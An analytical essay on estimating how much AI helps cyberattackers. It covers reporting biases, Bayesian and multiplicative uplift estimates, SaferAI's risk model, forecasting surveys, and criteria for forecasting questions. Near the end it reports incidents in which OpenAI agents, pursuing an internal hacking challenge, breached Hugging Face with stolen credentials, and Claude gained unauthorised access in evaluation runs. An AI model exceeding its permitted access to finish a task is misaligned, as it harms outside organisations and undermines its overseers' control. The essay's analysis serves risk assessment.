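Amazon could describe the FortiGate attacker in such detail because the attacker left plans, victims' data and source code on an open server. CrowdStrike found the ARTEX attacks on South Korean banks partly because the operators left their prompts and session histories in public folders. The operator of exploit_agent made a similar mistake. Much of the best evidence on how attackers use AI therefore comes from careless attackers, and, as with states, the most skilled attackers are largely missing from it.

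Even careless attackers can go unreported for weeks. Censys says the folders from the South Korean attacks had been open since mid-August, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike published its findings. Public reports of ARTEX activity from October and November may take at least as long to appear.

Attributing an attack to AI will also become less informative as more programmers use AI. An attacker who writes an exploit alone and then has a model tidy the code leaves much the same traces as one who gets the whole exploit from the model. If nearly all new software contains AI-written code, nearly all new attack tools will too, including those that attackers could have written without AI.

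Incident reports also make AI look more helpful than it is because they leave out novices who try it and give up. If a novice downloads ARTEX and can't get it working, there is no victim and nothing to report. Investigators who see ten break-ins by novices therefore can't tell whether 20 people tried, a success rate of 50%, or 10,000 did, a success rate of 0.1%.

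## How far should a defensive result move an estimate of uplift?

When a laboratory finds hundreds of bugs with AI, an estimate of how much AI helps novices should usually rise, but not by much. Two short calculations with invented inputs illustrate why, and show what kind of evidence would justify a bigger change. Researchers have also built full risk models that quantify uplift, mostly using expert estimates.

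### Bayes' rule and a laboratory's find

A reader might start out 30% confident that novices will gain materially from AI within a year. Developers' frameworks mostly don't quantify words like "materially", so here it means that the share of novices who can complete a specified attack rises by at least 10 percentage points.

A large laboratory then announces hundreds of bugs. The reader thinks this announcement was 90% likely if the hypothesis is true and 60% likely if it is false. Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

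0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 39%

The estimate rises by only nine points because the laboratory has a strong model, a custom scaffold and expert reviewers. The laboratory would probably find the bugs even if novices could do nothing with the same model.

Now suppose that people with no security training write the prompts, use only public tools and succeed. The reader thinks this result was 80% likely if the hypothesis is true and 20% likely if it is false, so the estimate rises from 30% to 63%. RAND's retest came fairly close to this test, although researchers ran the agent.

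| Evidence | Chance if novices gain | Chance if they don't | New estimate, from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory finds many bugs | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% |
| The same, when some laboratory was almost bound to | 0.9 | 0.85 | 31% |
| The laboratory's search finds nothing | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Untrained people succeed with public tools | 0.8 | 0.2 | 63% |
| Untrained people fail with public tools | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10% |

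The laboratory's search would have been far more informative if it had failed, because if experts with the best tools can't find bugs, novices almost certainly can't. But failures mostly go unpublished, and with many teams searching, readers will nearly always see a success. That raises the 0.6 towards 0.9, so the reader's estimate should change little.

Later announcements should move the estimate less than the first. The six campaigns described earlier all had expert help and access to source code. Once the first has shown that well-equipped teams can find bugs with AI, the reader should expect similar results from the others whether or not AI also helps novices. Treating the six as independent evidence would wrongly raise the estimate from 30% to 83%.

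The same find can justify a larger update about whether a well-funded team with its own experts would find more bugs with AI. The find might be 90% likely if they would and only 30% likely if they would not. A starting estimate of 30% would then rise to 56%.

### From 1,000 bugs to one that a novice can use

The second method counts how many bugs are still useful to an attacker after each step. For example, a defender confirms 1,000 bugs, of which 10% (100) are remotely reachable, meaning that an attacker can get at them over a network. Of those, 20% (20) get a working exploit. An attacker can reproduce half of the exploits (10) with their own model, and half of those bugs (5) are still unpatched on systems the attacker can reach. A novice who can recognise only one real bug in ten is left with 0.5.

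Ten times as many bugs would give the novice 5. A better model could raise that number further without finding more bugs. If it raised the exploit rate from 20% to 80% and tested exploits reliably enough for the novice to recognise nine in ten, the same 1,000 bugs would give the novice 18. Fast patching lowers the number. In a browser that updates itself, perhaps 5% of users are still exposed when the attacker is ready, which reduces the novice's 0.5 to 0.05.

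Because the shares are multiplied together, modest uncertainty about each one makes the result very uncertain. Low but defensible guesses (5%, 10%, 20%, 20% and 5%) give the novice 0.01 usable bugs, while high ones (20%, 60%, 90%, 70% and 80%) give about 60, or 6,000 times as many.

Multiplying averages also assumes that the stages are independent, which they aren't. A missing permission check is easier than a memory flaw to exploit, to reproduce *and* to recognise. Split the 100 reachable bugs into two groups, keeping the averages the same:

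| | 50 simple bugs | 50 difficult bugs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a working exploit | 36% | 4% | 20% |
| Attacker can reproduce it | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Novice recognises it | 18% | 2% | 10% |

With half of each group unpatched, the novice now gets about 1.5 usable bugs, three times as many as before. But people may hurry to patch the simple bugs because they are so dangerous. If only 20% of the simple bugs and 80% of the difficult ones stay unpatched, the novice is back to about 0.6.

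We also can't tell from an average of 0.5 bugs per novice how many novices recognise any. If every novice has an independent 10% chance of recognising each of the five bugs, 41% of them recognise at least one. If one novice in ten recognises all five and the rest recognise none, only 10% do.

Even a perfect version of this chain would measure usable bugs rather than uplift, because it leaves out what attackers can already do without AI. Half an extra bug adds little for a novice who can already download 20 working exploits, but a single exploit could be enough for a novice who has none to attack thousands of systems.

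### A model of nine kinds of attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents a much fuller chain of estimates that does include a baseline. Its model, developed mainly at SaferAI, covers nine scenarios and uses RAND's scale of attackers, from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the best-resourced state operations). For each scenario, the model calculates an expected annual loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success.

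| Attacker | Scenario | Expected loss with the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, an amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing to redirect invoices | Largest rise |
| OC2, one to three criminals with about $10,000 | Data theft with bought passwords | Rises |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell | Rises |
| OC3, about ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a website with traffic | Rises |
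| OC3 | Ransomware against small firms | Rises |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large firms | Falls |
| OC4, leading state-level groups | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Rises |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a major electricity company | Rises |
| OC5, a top state unit | Spying on a weapons maker | Falls |

For example, Murray and colleagues start their baseline for ransomware against small firms with about 700 affiliates, groups that use ransomware supplied by a larger gang. They assume that about 200 of these have roughly ten members, that 80 of the 200 attack firms of the right size, that 32 both steal and encrypt data, and that about 10 (plausibly 1 to 40) break in through software vulnerabilities. Each group makes about 200 attempts a year.

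For the attack itself they use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Nine steps can fail. Each works at least half the time, but the attacker has to get through all nine, and the chance of that is 6.4%. A success costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the expected loss is:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

On these figures, better bug-finding could raise the success rate only so far, because the first step, breaking in, already works 60% of the time. If AI made that step certain and changed nothing else, the chance of a successful attack would rise from 6.4% to 10.7%, and the expected loss to about $170 million. The remaining steps limit the gain, as in the bottleneck calculation for states. But if easy exploits also doubled both the number of groups and the number of attempts per group, the loss would quadruple to about $680 million.

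### How benchmark scores enter the model

Murray and colleagues compare three levels of AI. At the baseline, attackers get no meaningful help from AI. The "state of the art" level represents the best systems of October 2025, and the "saturated" level represents a system that can do even the hardest tasks chosen from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench is a set of about 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay for bug reports.

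Experts then estimate, for example, an attacker's chance of completing a certain step with a model that can solve Cybench tasks up to a certain difficulty. The conversion from scores to difficulty is crude. The best system on BountyBench found five bugs, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest bugs add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so the conversion treats this system as able to find the 14 easiest bugs and none of the harder ones. Some steps have no suitable benchmark. For example, the estimate of whether a victim pays the ransom depends on Cybench because Cybench includes cryptography tasks.

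Benchmarks can also understate what attackers could do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside groups have reportedly used scaffolds to get more hacking ability from some models than the developers' pre-release tests had shown.

The model separates "efficacy uplift", the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it, from volume uplift:

volume uplift = (attempts per attacker × attackers, with AI) / (attempts per attacker × attackers, at baseline)

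For ransomware against small firms, the baseline is 200 × 10 = 2,000 attempts a year. The most likely values with late-2025 AI are about 215 attempts and 12 groups, a volume uplift of roughly 1.3. At the saturated level they are 250 and 18, which gives about 2.2. (Murray and colleagues use averages rather than most likely values, so their own ratios differ.)

### What the model found

Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of late 2025, and were much higher still at the saturated level. AI didn't consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. Volume uplift was largest for phishing and for data theft with bought passwords, neither of which needs a newly found bug. So even if all these estimates are right, the zero-days a laboratory finds are weak evidence about the attacks with the most volume uplift.

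The two falls come from estimates that a language model produced, so they probably don't mean that AI hinders spies and ransomware gangs. Murray and colleagues asked nine human experts about only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. Consulting them cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other scenarios, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five expert personas, such as a malware analyst, and used its answers. The model predicted that current AI tools would create friction for these spies and gangs. It also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages even where it expected little change.

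Where human experts and the language model both gave estimates, their probabilities were close, but the model's figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk was much larger with the experts' estimates, in places more than ten times as large. In this scenario, the estimated risk can therefore depend more on who supplies the numbers than on the level of AI the attackers have.

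Even a single set of estimates can have wide ranges. In the language model's version of the scenario, the expected loss with late-2025 AI is most likely about $103 million, but the 90% range runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion. The method of combining the estimates also affects the result. Multiplying the most likely values for the nine steps gives an 11% chance of success, whereas the most common result in 100,000 simulated draws was 1.6%, because a low draw at any step lowers the whole product.

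Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Can experts supply the missing numbers?

The human estimates also have problems. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert hadn't noticed the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. The experts also disagreed about what holds criminals back. Some thought AI would bring in new ransomware groups, while others said the main barriers aren't technical, noting that the LockBit gang asked would-be affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin.

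Discussion can bring experts closer to agreement, but it can't make up for the lack of measurements linking a Cybench score to the number of firms that criminals attack. The ranges also don't cover mistakes in the model's structure. According to a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), they reflect each expert's uncertainty "within the bounds of the model".

Those bounds leave out a lot, because the model assumes that its inputs are independent, that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't respond. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a summary for a wider audience, SaferAI adds that it hasn't yet checked the results against real incidents.

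A critic who commented on that summary would rather ask experts directly how much damage they expect, because attacks could multiply once one proves profitable, and victims who lose enough money will improve their defences. An expert can take both into account in an overall judgement, but the model's fixed multiplication leaves no room for them. SaferAI's team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts who give an overall figure may be imagining different attacks. The critic answered that if experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree with the way the model combines the steps.

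The critic is right that the missing reactions could change the answer more than better estimates of any single step. But people making overall judgements can easily forget to subtract the baseline. For example, one of the 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) wrote that attacks involving AI already cost the world far more than $20 billion a year. Even if that is true, the total includes damage the same criminals would have done without AI.

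### Forecasts about computer worms

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of GovAI, a research institute, tried both approaches on a narrower question. They surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) between July 2025 and January 2026. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents.

The survey was about worms (malicious programs that spread by themselves), particularly those that destroy or encrypt data. Respondents considered a world in which frontier AI lets 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an "elite exploit" in three months of full-time work. Such an exploit needs no action by the victim, gives the attacker a high level of control and works on more than 10 million systems. By default, respondents assumed that anyone could download the AI and that it had no safeguards.

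Multiplying estimates of the attackers' ability, their willingness and the likely damage gave an increase in expected losses of roughly $1–10 billion a year. When respondents estimated the totals directly, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected damage rose two- to fivefold. The two approaches gave roughly the same size of effect, which is mildly reassuring, but the respondents had all read an earlier version of the same report, so their answers weren't independent of its reasoning.

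Halstead and Righetti also cite real-world evidence about which step matters most. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked elite exploits from the US National Security Agency. Within two months, attackers had used them in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms, which Halstead and Righetti estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage, respectively. Once attackers had the exploits, they could evidently do the remaining work. But Halstead and Righetti note that states, rather than amateurs, have carried out the recent major worm attacks, so the leak doesn't show that a novice could have done that work.

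The median expert expected AI to reach the 25% mark in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti say these forecasts, which predate Mythos Preview, now look conservative because the model can write exploits, the step they had identified as the bottleneck. For these forecasts, a few working exploits should therefore count for more than hundreds of extra bugs. Halstead and Righetti still don't think AI has reached the mark, because no version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards was public when they wrote, but they couldn't rule out that an open-weight model of the same strength would reach it.

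## Which forecasting questions measure uplift rather than laboratory capability?

The respondents in Halstead and Righetti's survey knew which attackers they were forecasting about, how long those attackers would have and what counted as an elite exploit. Many public forecasting questions about AI and hacking leave out at least one of these. A forecasting question asks for the probability of an event by a certain date, and somebody later resolves it by deciding from written criteria whether the event happened. If the criteria don't mention an attacker, a laboratory's own work can produce a Yes.

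### What existing questions measure

A question about AI and hacking can measure what the best systems can do (capability), who can use them (access), how much they help people in a trial (uplift), what attackers do with them (use) or how much damage follows (harm).

Capability questions are the easiest to resolve, because developers publish the answers. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved...* (2025) asks when OpenAI will first give a model its top cyber ratings. Its one forecaster expected the "Critical" rating nearly eight months later than it came. But OpenAI sometimes assigns a rating because it can't rule out danger, so the question partly measures OpenAI's caution. On Manifold, where people mostly bet play money, *Will an AI agent autonomously discover and report a novel security vulnerability* requires only one CVE that credits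 an AI agent with finding a flaw by its own analysis, which any defender with a good scaffold could supply.

Manifold's *Stephen Casper* (2026), a question named after the AI researcher whose prediction it tests, is about whether a system with cyber abilities like Mythos Preview's will be widely available by the end of 2026. A commercial model could satisfy the wording even if it refuses most attackers' requests, so a Yes wouldn't show that attackers could use those abilities.

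The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) combines use and harm. Its criteria are long and careful, with a list of 19 countries and, in most cases, a minimum outage of two hours. But any credible report calling the attack "AI-powered" was enough to establish AI's part in it, and AI-written phishing emails counted. If a state had written its phishing emails with a chatbot and then caused a blackout it could have caused without AI, the question would have resolved Yes. Pure espionage didn't count, so the question would have resolved No for an operation like GTG-1002's, however much Claude had helped.

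The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters, asked about harm in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Its panel forecast the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI, first assuming slow AI progress until 2030 and then assuming rapid progress. The median expert expected losses in 2031 to be 52% higher with rapid progress. This comparison estimates the effect of faster progress but not the total effect of AI, because the slow scenario also includes AI. Many respondents also expected deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to drive the losses, so much of the difference could come from fraudsters who never break into a computer.

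| What it measures | Question | Forecast or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Metaculus: when will OpenAI first report a "Critical" cyber rating? | Forecast 23 April 2027; happened 1 September 2026 |
| Capability | Manifold: will a CVE credit an AI agent with a find by the end of 2026? | 90% |
| Access | Manifold: will Mythos-like abilities be widely available by the end of 2026? | 90% |
| Close to uplift | Halstead and Righetti: when will AI let 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an elite exploit in three months? | Experts 2031, superforecasters 2029 |
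| Use and harm | RAND Forecasting Initiative: will a state's AI-enabled attack disrupt a G20 country's infrastructure before July 2026? | 4% from 67 forecasters; resolved No |
| Harm | Forecasting Research Institute: how large will reported cybercrime losses be in 2031? | $46 billion with slow AI progress, $70 billion with rapid progress |

Halstead and Righetti's question comes closest to measuring uplift because it specifies the attackers, their deadline and their task. But resolving it properly would require a trial in which lone hackers worked full-time for three months.

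### When nobody helped an attacker

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, detected an intruder stealing data from its systems and alerted the FBI. The intruder was a large group of OpenAI's agents, according to PolitiFact's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* cites METR's finding that about 700 of them attacked the company directly over six days in July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had set the agents an internal hacking challenge called ExploitGym, and they used stolen credentials, among other methods, to try to complete it, according to Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen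 Is Happening*.

The Hugging Face breach would have resolved a question about whether AI would "carry out a cyberattack on a company" in 2026 as Yes, although no attacker had received any help. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* points out that the basic British hacking offence requires intent to gain unauthorised access, which seems to have been absent here. The breach is strong evidence of capability, but it didn't give anyone else access to models this capable. OpenAI and Anthropic still controlled who could use them, as Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* notes.

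Other such events have occurred. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems.

In late 2025, forecasters' median date for Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) was 20 November 2028. On a plain reading of the title, the Hugging Face breach qualifies, and it came more than two years before that date. The question is reasonable, but its answer doesn't measure how much AI helps human attackers. A similar Manifold question, *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, is meant to track AI acting *without* human guidance, according to its background. Excluding laboratory accidents isn't enough to make such questions measure help to attackers. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously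 access restricted high-risk systems or data* counts only deployed systems, "not just a lab demo", but it still concerns AI acting on its own initiative.

Other wordings fail because defenders' work affects how they resolve. "Attackers exploit an AI-found vulnerability" resolves Yes on CVE-2026-1731, the BeyondTrust flaw that Hacktron found and disclosed, and on CVE-2026-26980, the only one of Anthropic's published finds that Garrity had confirmed as exploited by mid-2026. "CVEs credit AI with at least *N* finds" depends heavily on how much defenders spend on searching and how quickly maintainers can process the reports.

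| Event | "Attackers exploit an AI-found vulnerability" | "AI carries out a cyberattack on a company" | "CVEs credit Anthropic's AI with 200 finds" | Did AI help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use the BeyondTrust flaw after Hacktron's disclosure | Yes | No | No | No sign of it |
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's CVEs rise from 126 to 230 | No | No | Yes | Not shown |
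| Criminals prepare a zero-day with AI, May 2026 | No, if Google stopped it in time | No | No | Probably, by an unknown amount |
| A low-skilled attacker enters 600 FortiGate firewalls | No, the attacker used weak passwords | Unclear, since a person directed it | No | Probably, mostly after the break-ins |

None of the clear Yes answers comes from the two events in which AI probably helped an attacker. Someone following only these three questions would have become more worried about attackers for the wrong reasons and missed the FortiGate campaign.

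### What a sound question has to specify

"Will AI help hackers break into companies in 2027?" is about the right subject, but nobody could resolve it because "hackers" covers both a teenager and an intelligence service. The criteria could define a novice as someone with no security job or qualification and fewer than 20 hours of hacking practice, and a criminal group by its record. A question about real attacks should also count only those in which a person meant to gain unauthorised access, which rules out the Hugging Face breach.

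Question writers then have to specify which models count and whether their safeguards are on. Refusals hindered some people in Aguirre and colleagues' trial, but real criminals may have better access. Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers obtaining anonymous premium accounts in bulk. A trial that gives each person one ordinary account measures uplift with that level of access, which the criteria should state.

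Expert help is harder to define because experts wrote nearly all the software involved. A fair rule allows any scaffold the public can download and bars help tailored to the target. RAND's retest by Sperisen and colleagues came close to following this rule.

A forecasting question's budget should cover both time and money, including failed runs. The retest cost less than $20 in total, and a Forescout test with the Chinese model DeepSeek cost less than 70 cents, according to TechInformed. A $50 cap would therefore be ample for attacks on easy targets, but a laboratory's thousand-run search would cost many times more.

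Most public forecasting questions lack a baseline. Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal role...* (2025) comes closer than most, because a cause has to make some difference to the result. But judging whether AI played an "important causal role" requires an estimate of what the attackers would have done without it. A trial can estimate this with a control group. For a real group of attackers, the best available substitute may be its own past performance, although groups also improve by hiring people.

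A forecasting question needs to define the task as precisely as the outcome. Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way* set clear thresholds for damage, such as $10 million, but a commenter still asked whether mass phishing with AI-written emails would count. A criterion such as "copies a marked file from the server within eight hours" is less open to interpretation.

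Choosing the source in advance prevents disputes. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, the Metaculus users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether people would "widely" attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack. It resolved No, but in a borderline case someone would have had to decide how many newspapers counted as "widely". The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many global victims of data-leaking ransomware will there be* (2025) used one published count and resolved a week after it closed. But that count had fallen from 965 victims in March 2025 to 528 in April, so a monthly figure can nearly halve or double for reasons unrelated to AI.

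Finally, the resolution criteria have to cover cases where the source is unsure. They can require a stated level of confidence and a particular kind of evidence, and set a date after which revisions no longer count. Otherwise, one resolver could count "likely AI-assisted" as a Yes and another could count it as a No.

### Four questions written out

The numbers in these questions are choices that a question writer could change. The first measures uplift directly.

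> **Will access to an AI agent raise novices' completion rate for a full attack by at least 20 percentage points, compared with internet access without AI?** This question resolves on the first randomised trial that meets the following conditions. The trial must begin on or after 1 January 2027, and a university, government body or non-profit that doesn't sell the tested model must publish it by 31 December 2028. Each group must contain at least 60 novices, meaning people with no security job or qualification and fewer than 20 hours of hacking practice. One group may use any publicly available agent and model, with normal safeguards and up to $50 of model use. The other may use the web and any free hacking tool, but no language model, including AI answers in search results. Everyone has eight hours and installs their own tools, and staff may repair only the trial's equipment. The task is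 to get from first access to a marked file on a simulated company network. If a trial has several such tasks, only the one its organisers registered beforehand as the main test counts. The question resolves Yes if the AI group's completion rate is at least 20 points higher and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. It resolves No on any other result, and is void if no trial qualifies.

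Suppose 10% of novices succeed without AI, and the question resolves Yes if a trial shows that AI raises this rate by at least 20 percentage points. If 20% succeed with AI, a trial with 60 people in each group has about a 6% chance of giving a false Yes. If 40% succeed with AI, the chance of a false No is about 9%. If the true difference is exactly 20 points, each answer is about equally likely, which is unavoidable near any threshold. A correct Yes could still mislead readers if the simulated network had no defenders.

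The larger risk is that nobody runs a suitable trial in time to resolve the question. RAND's trial took about nine months from start to publication. If no trial appears, voiding the question is better than resolving it No, because a missing trial isn't evidence of low uplift.

The second question replaces the participants with generic prompts, so it can resolve sooner.

> Will AISI or its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), report that an open-weight model built working exploits for at least half of a set of known vulnerabilities, at an average cost of no more than $50 per flaw? The first qualifying test that either institute publishes in 2027 resolves the question. The set must contain at least ten flaws in widely used server software. All must have become public after the model's release, and none may have had a public working exploit when the test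 began. Prompts may give the program's name, version and CVE entry, but no other hints about the flaw or how to exploit it. The model may use any scaffold that was free to download a month before the test. Staff may restart stalled runs but may not correct the model's work. Costs are calculated at market prices and include failed runs. An exploit counts if it gives the access that the CVE entry describes on an unaltered copy of the program. The question resolves No if the model exploits fewer than half of the flaws or exceeds the cost limit. A test doesn't qualify if its report leaves out the prompts or costs and the institute doesn't supply them within 60 days. If no test qualifies, the question is void.

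This question strictly measures capability, but without most of a laboratory's advantages. The rule against public exploits adds a rough baseline, because a novice couldn't just download an exploit. The question could resolve Yes even without uplift, because professionals would install and run the model, which many novices might not manage. It could resolve No despite uplift if the institute chooses difficult memory flaws when simple web flaws would be enough for most criminals.

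The two institutes have already tested the open-weight Kimi K3 together, but the question could still end up void if they keep the prompts private for safety reasons or choose different tasks.

The third question is about real attackers.

> Will Google Threat Intelligence Group report that, in 2027, a criminal group with no earlier record of using zero-days used a zero-day exploit it had developed with AI?
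>
> The report must appear by 30 June 2028 and give the group's name or tracking label. Google must have tracked the group for at least 12 months before the attack, and no public report by Google, Microsoft or CrowdStrike may link it to an earlier zero-day. The group must have used the exploit against a real organisation before a patch existed. By 30 June 2028, Google must also have high confidence that AI helped the group find the flaw or write the exploit, and must cite evidence beyond the style of the code, such as prompts or account records. Exploits the group bought don't count, nor do attacks that AI agents began without human direction. If any of these conditions isn't met, the question resolves No.

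The May 2026 zero-day would not have met these criteria. Google didn't identify the "prominent" groups behind it, and its published evidence for the use of AI came from the exploit itself. The 12-month rule is there because experienced criminals may have no record under a new name. A false Yes is still possible if the group hired a good exploit writer who would have succeeded without AI.

A false No is much more likely. Suppose AI lets three criminal groups develop their first zero-day in 2027. If Google has a 20% chance of getting good enough evidence about each, the chance of a Yes is 49%. If that 20% drops to 5% because the groups run models on their own machines, the chance of a Yes falls to 14%. This question always resolves, but a No could mean either that AI gave such groups little help or that Google couldn't detect the help.

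The last question is about capability, and its title makes that clear.

Will an organisation show that an AI system found and exploited at least five previously unknown flaws in commercial firewalls or remote-access products without their source code? This question measures laboratory capability, because a Yes would show what a well-equipped team can do but not that any attacker had gained. The system must find the flaws on or after 1 January 2027, and the organisation must publish an account that describes everything people did by 31 December 2027. The products must come from at least two manufacturers, which must confirm each flaw in a public notice by the same date. The system may use any model, scaffold and budget, including unreleased models. People may choose the products, supply the software and equipment, and start the system, but may not point out a flaw or repair an exploit. The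 question resolves No if any of these conditions is not met.

This question should resolve on time, and companies have a commercial reason to publish a success. That motive could also lead a company to understate how much its staff helped, which would produce a false Yes. A false No could result if a team keeps its success secret or a manufacturer fixes the flaws without publishing a notice. The answer would matter most for estimates about states, which favour these products and already have the experts and equipment that the question allows.

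### Rare events and late answers

Forecasters can reasonably object that answers to uplift questions come too late to be useful. A company may have to decide within weeks whether to release a model, while a trial takes most of a year and its results can soon be out of date, as RAND's were. In Metaculus' *When will an agentized LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023), forecasters expected an agent to do significant harm by about May 2024, but a year later nobody had resolved the question.

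Benchmark questions avoid this delay. Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025*, for example, had a fixed date, a set list of tasks and a named source. It allowed scaffolds as long as they gave the AI no unfair advantage over the humans who had tried the tasks. Questions like this also resolve often enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes, unlike questions about rare attacks. We probably need such proxies for quick decisions, but they are only useful if we know how strongly they are connected to uplift.

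Paired questions make that connection explicit. Before the proxy resolves, forecasters estimate the chance of a Yes in the novice trial twice, first assuming that the proxy will resolve Yes and then assuming that it will resolve No. With *U* for a Yes in the trial and *C* for a Yes on the proxy, the overall forecast is:

P(U) = P(U | C) × P(C) + P(U | not C) × (1 − P(C))

Here is an invented set of answers, assuming that a trial takes place and neither proxy is void:

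| Proxy | Chance of a Yes on the proxy | Trial forecast if Yes | Trial forecast if No | Trial forecast now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI exploits firewalls without source code | 80% | 41% | 34% | 40% |
| Open-weight model passes the $50 test | 70% | 50% | 15% | 40% |

These forecasters would raise their estimate by one point if a laboratory exploited the firewalls, and by ten if the open-weight model passed its test. They would have less excuse to overreact to an impressive announcement, because they would have written these numbers down beforehand. The table also shows that if both tests cost the same, the $50 test is the better proxy to pay for, because they would learn far more about novices from it.

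A pair of conditional questions can also link uplift to harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic if AI enabled 10% of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and again if it enabled 50%. In a cyber version, experts could estimate how much ransomware victims would lose if 10% or 50% of novices could complete a specified attack with AI. The questions would also need to include the percentage who could do so without AI, as a baseline.

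Pairs of conditional forecasts answer only part of the objection. They make a quick proxy more useful, but nobody can check the forecasts until the trial has happened, and even then they can score only the one whose condition came true. The difference between the two forecasts may not be the effect of the proxy event, because a world in which open-weight models pass the $50 test may also have better closed models and better defenders. Repeating the same pair for each major open-weight release would help, as long as the trials included at least a few models that passed and a few that failed.
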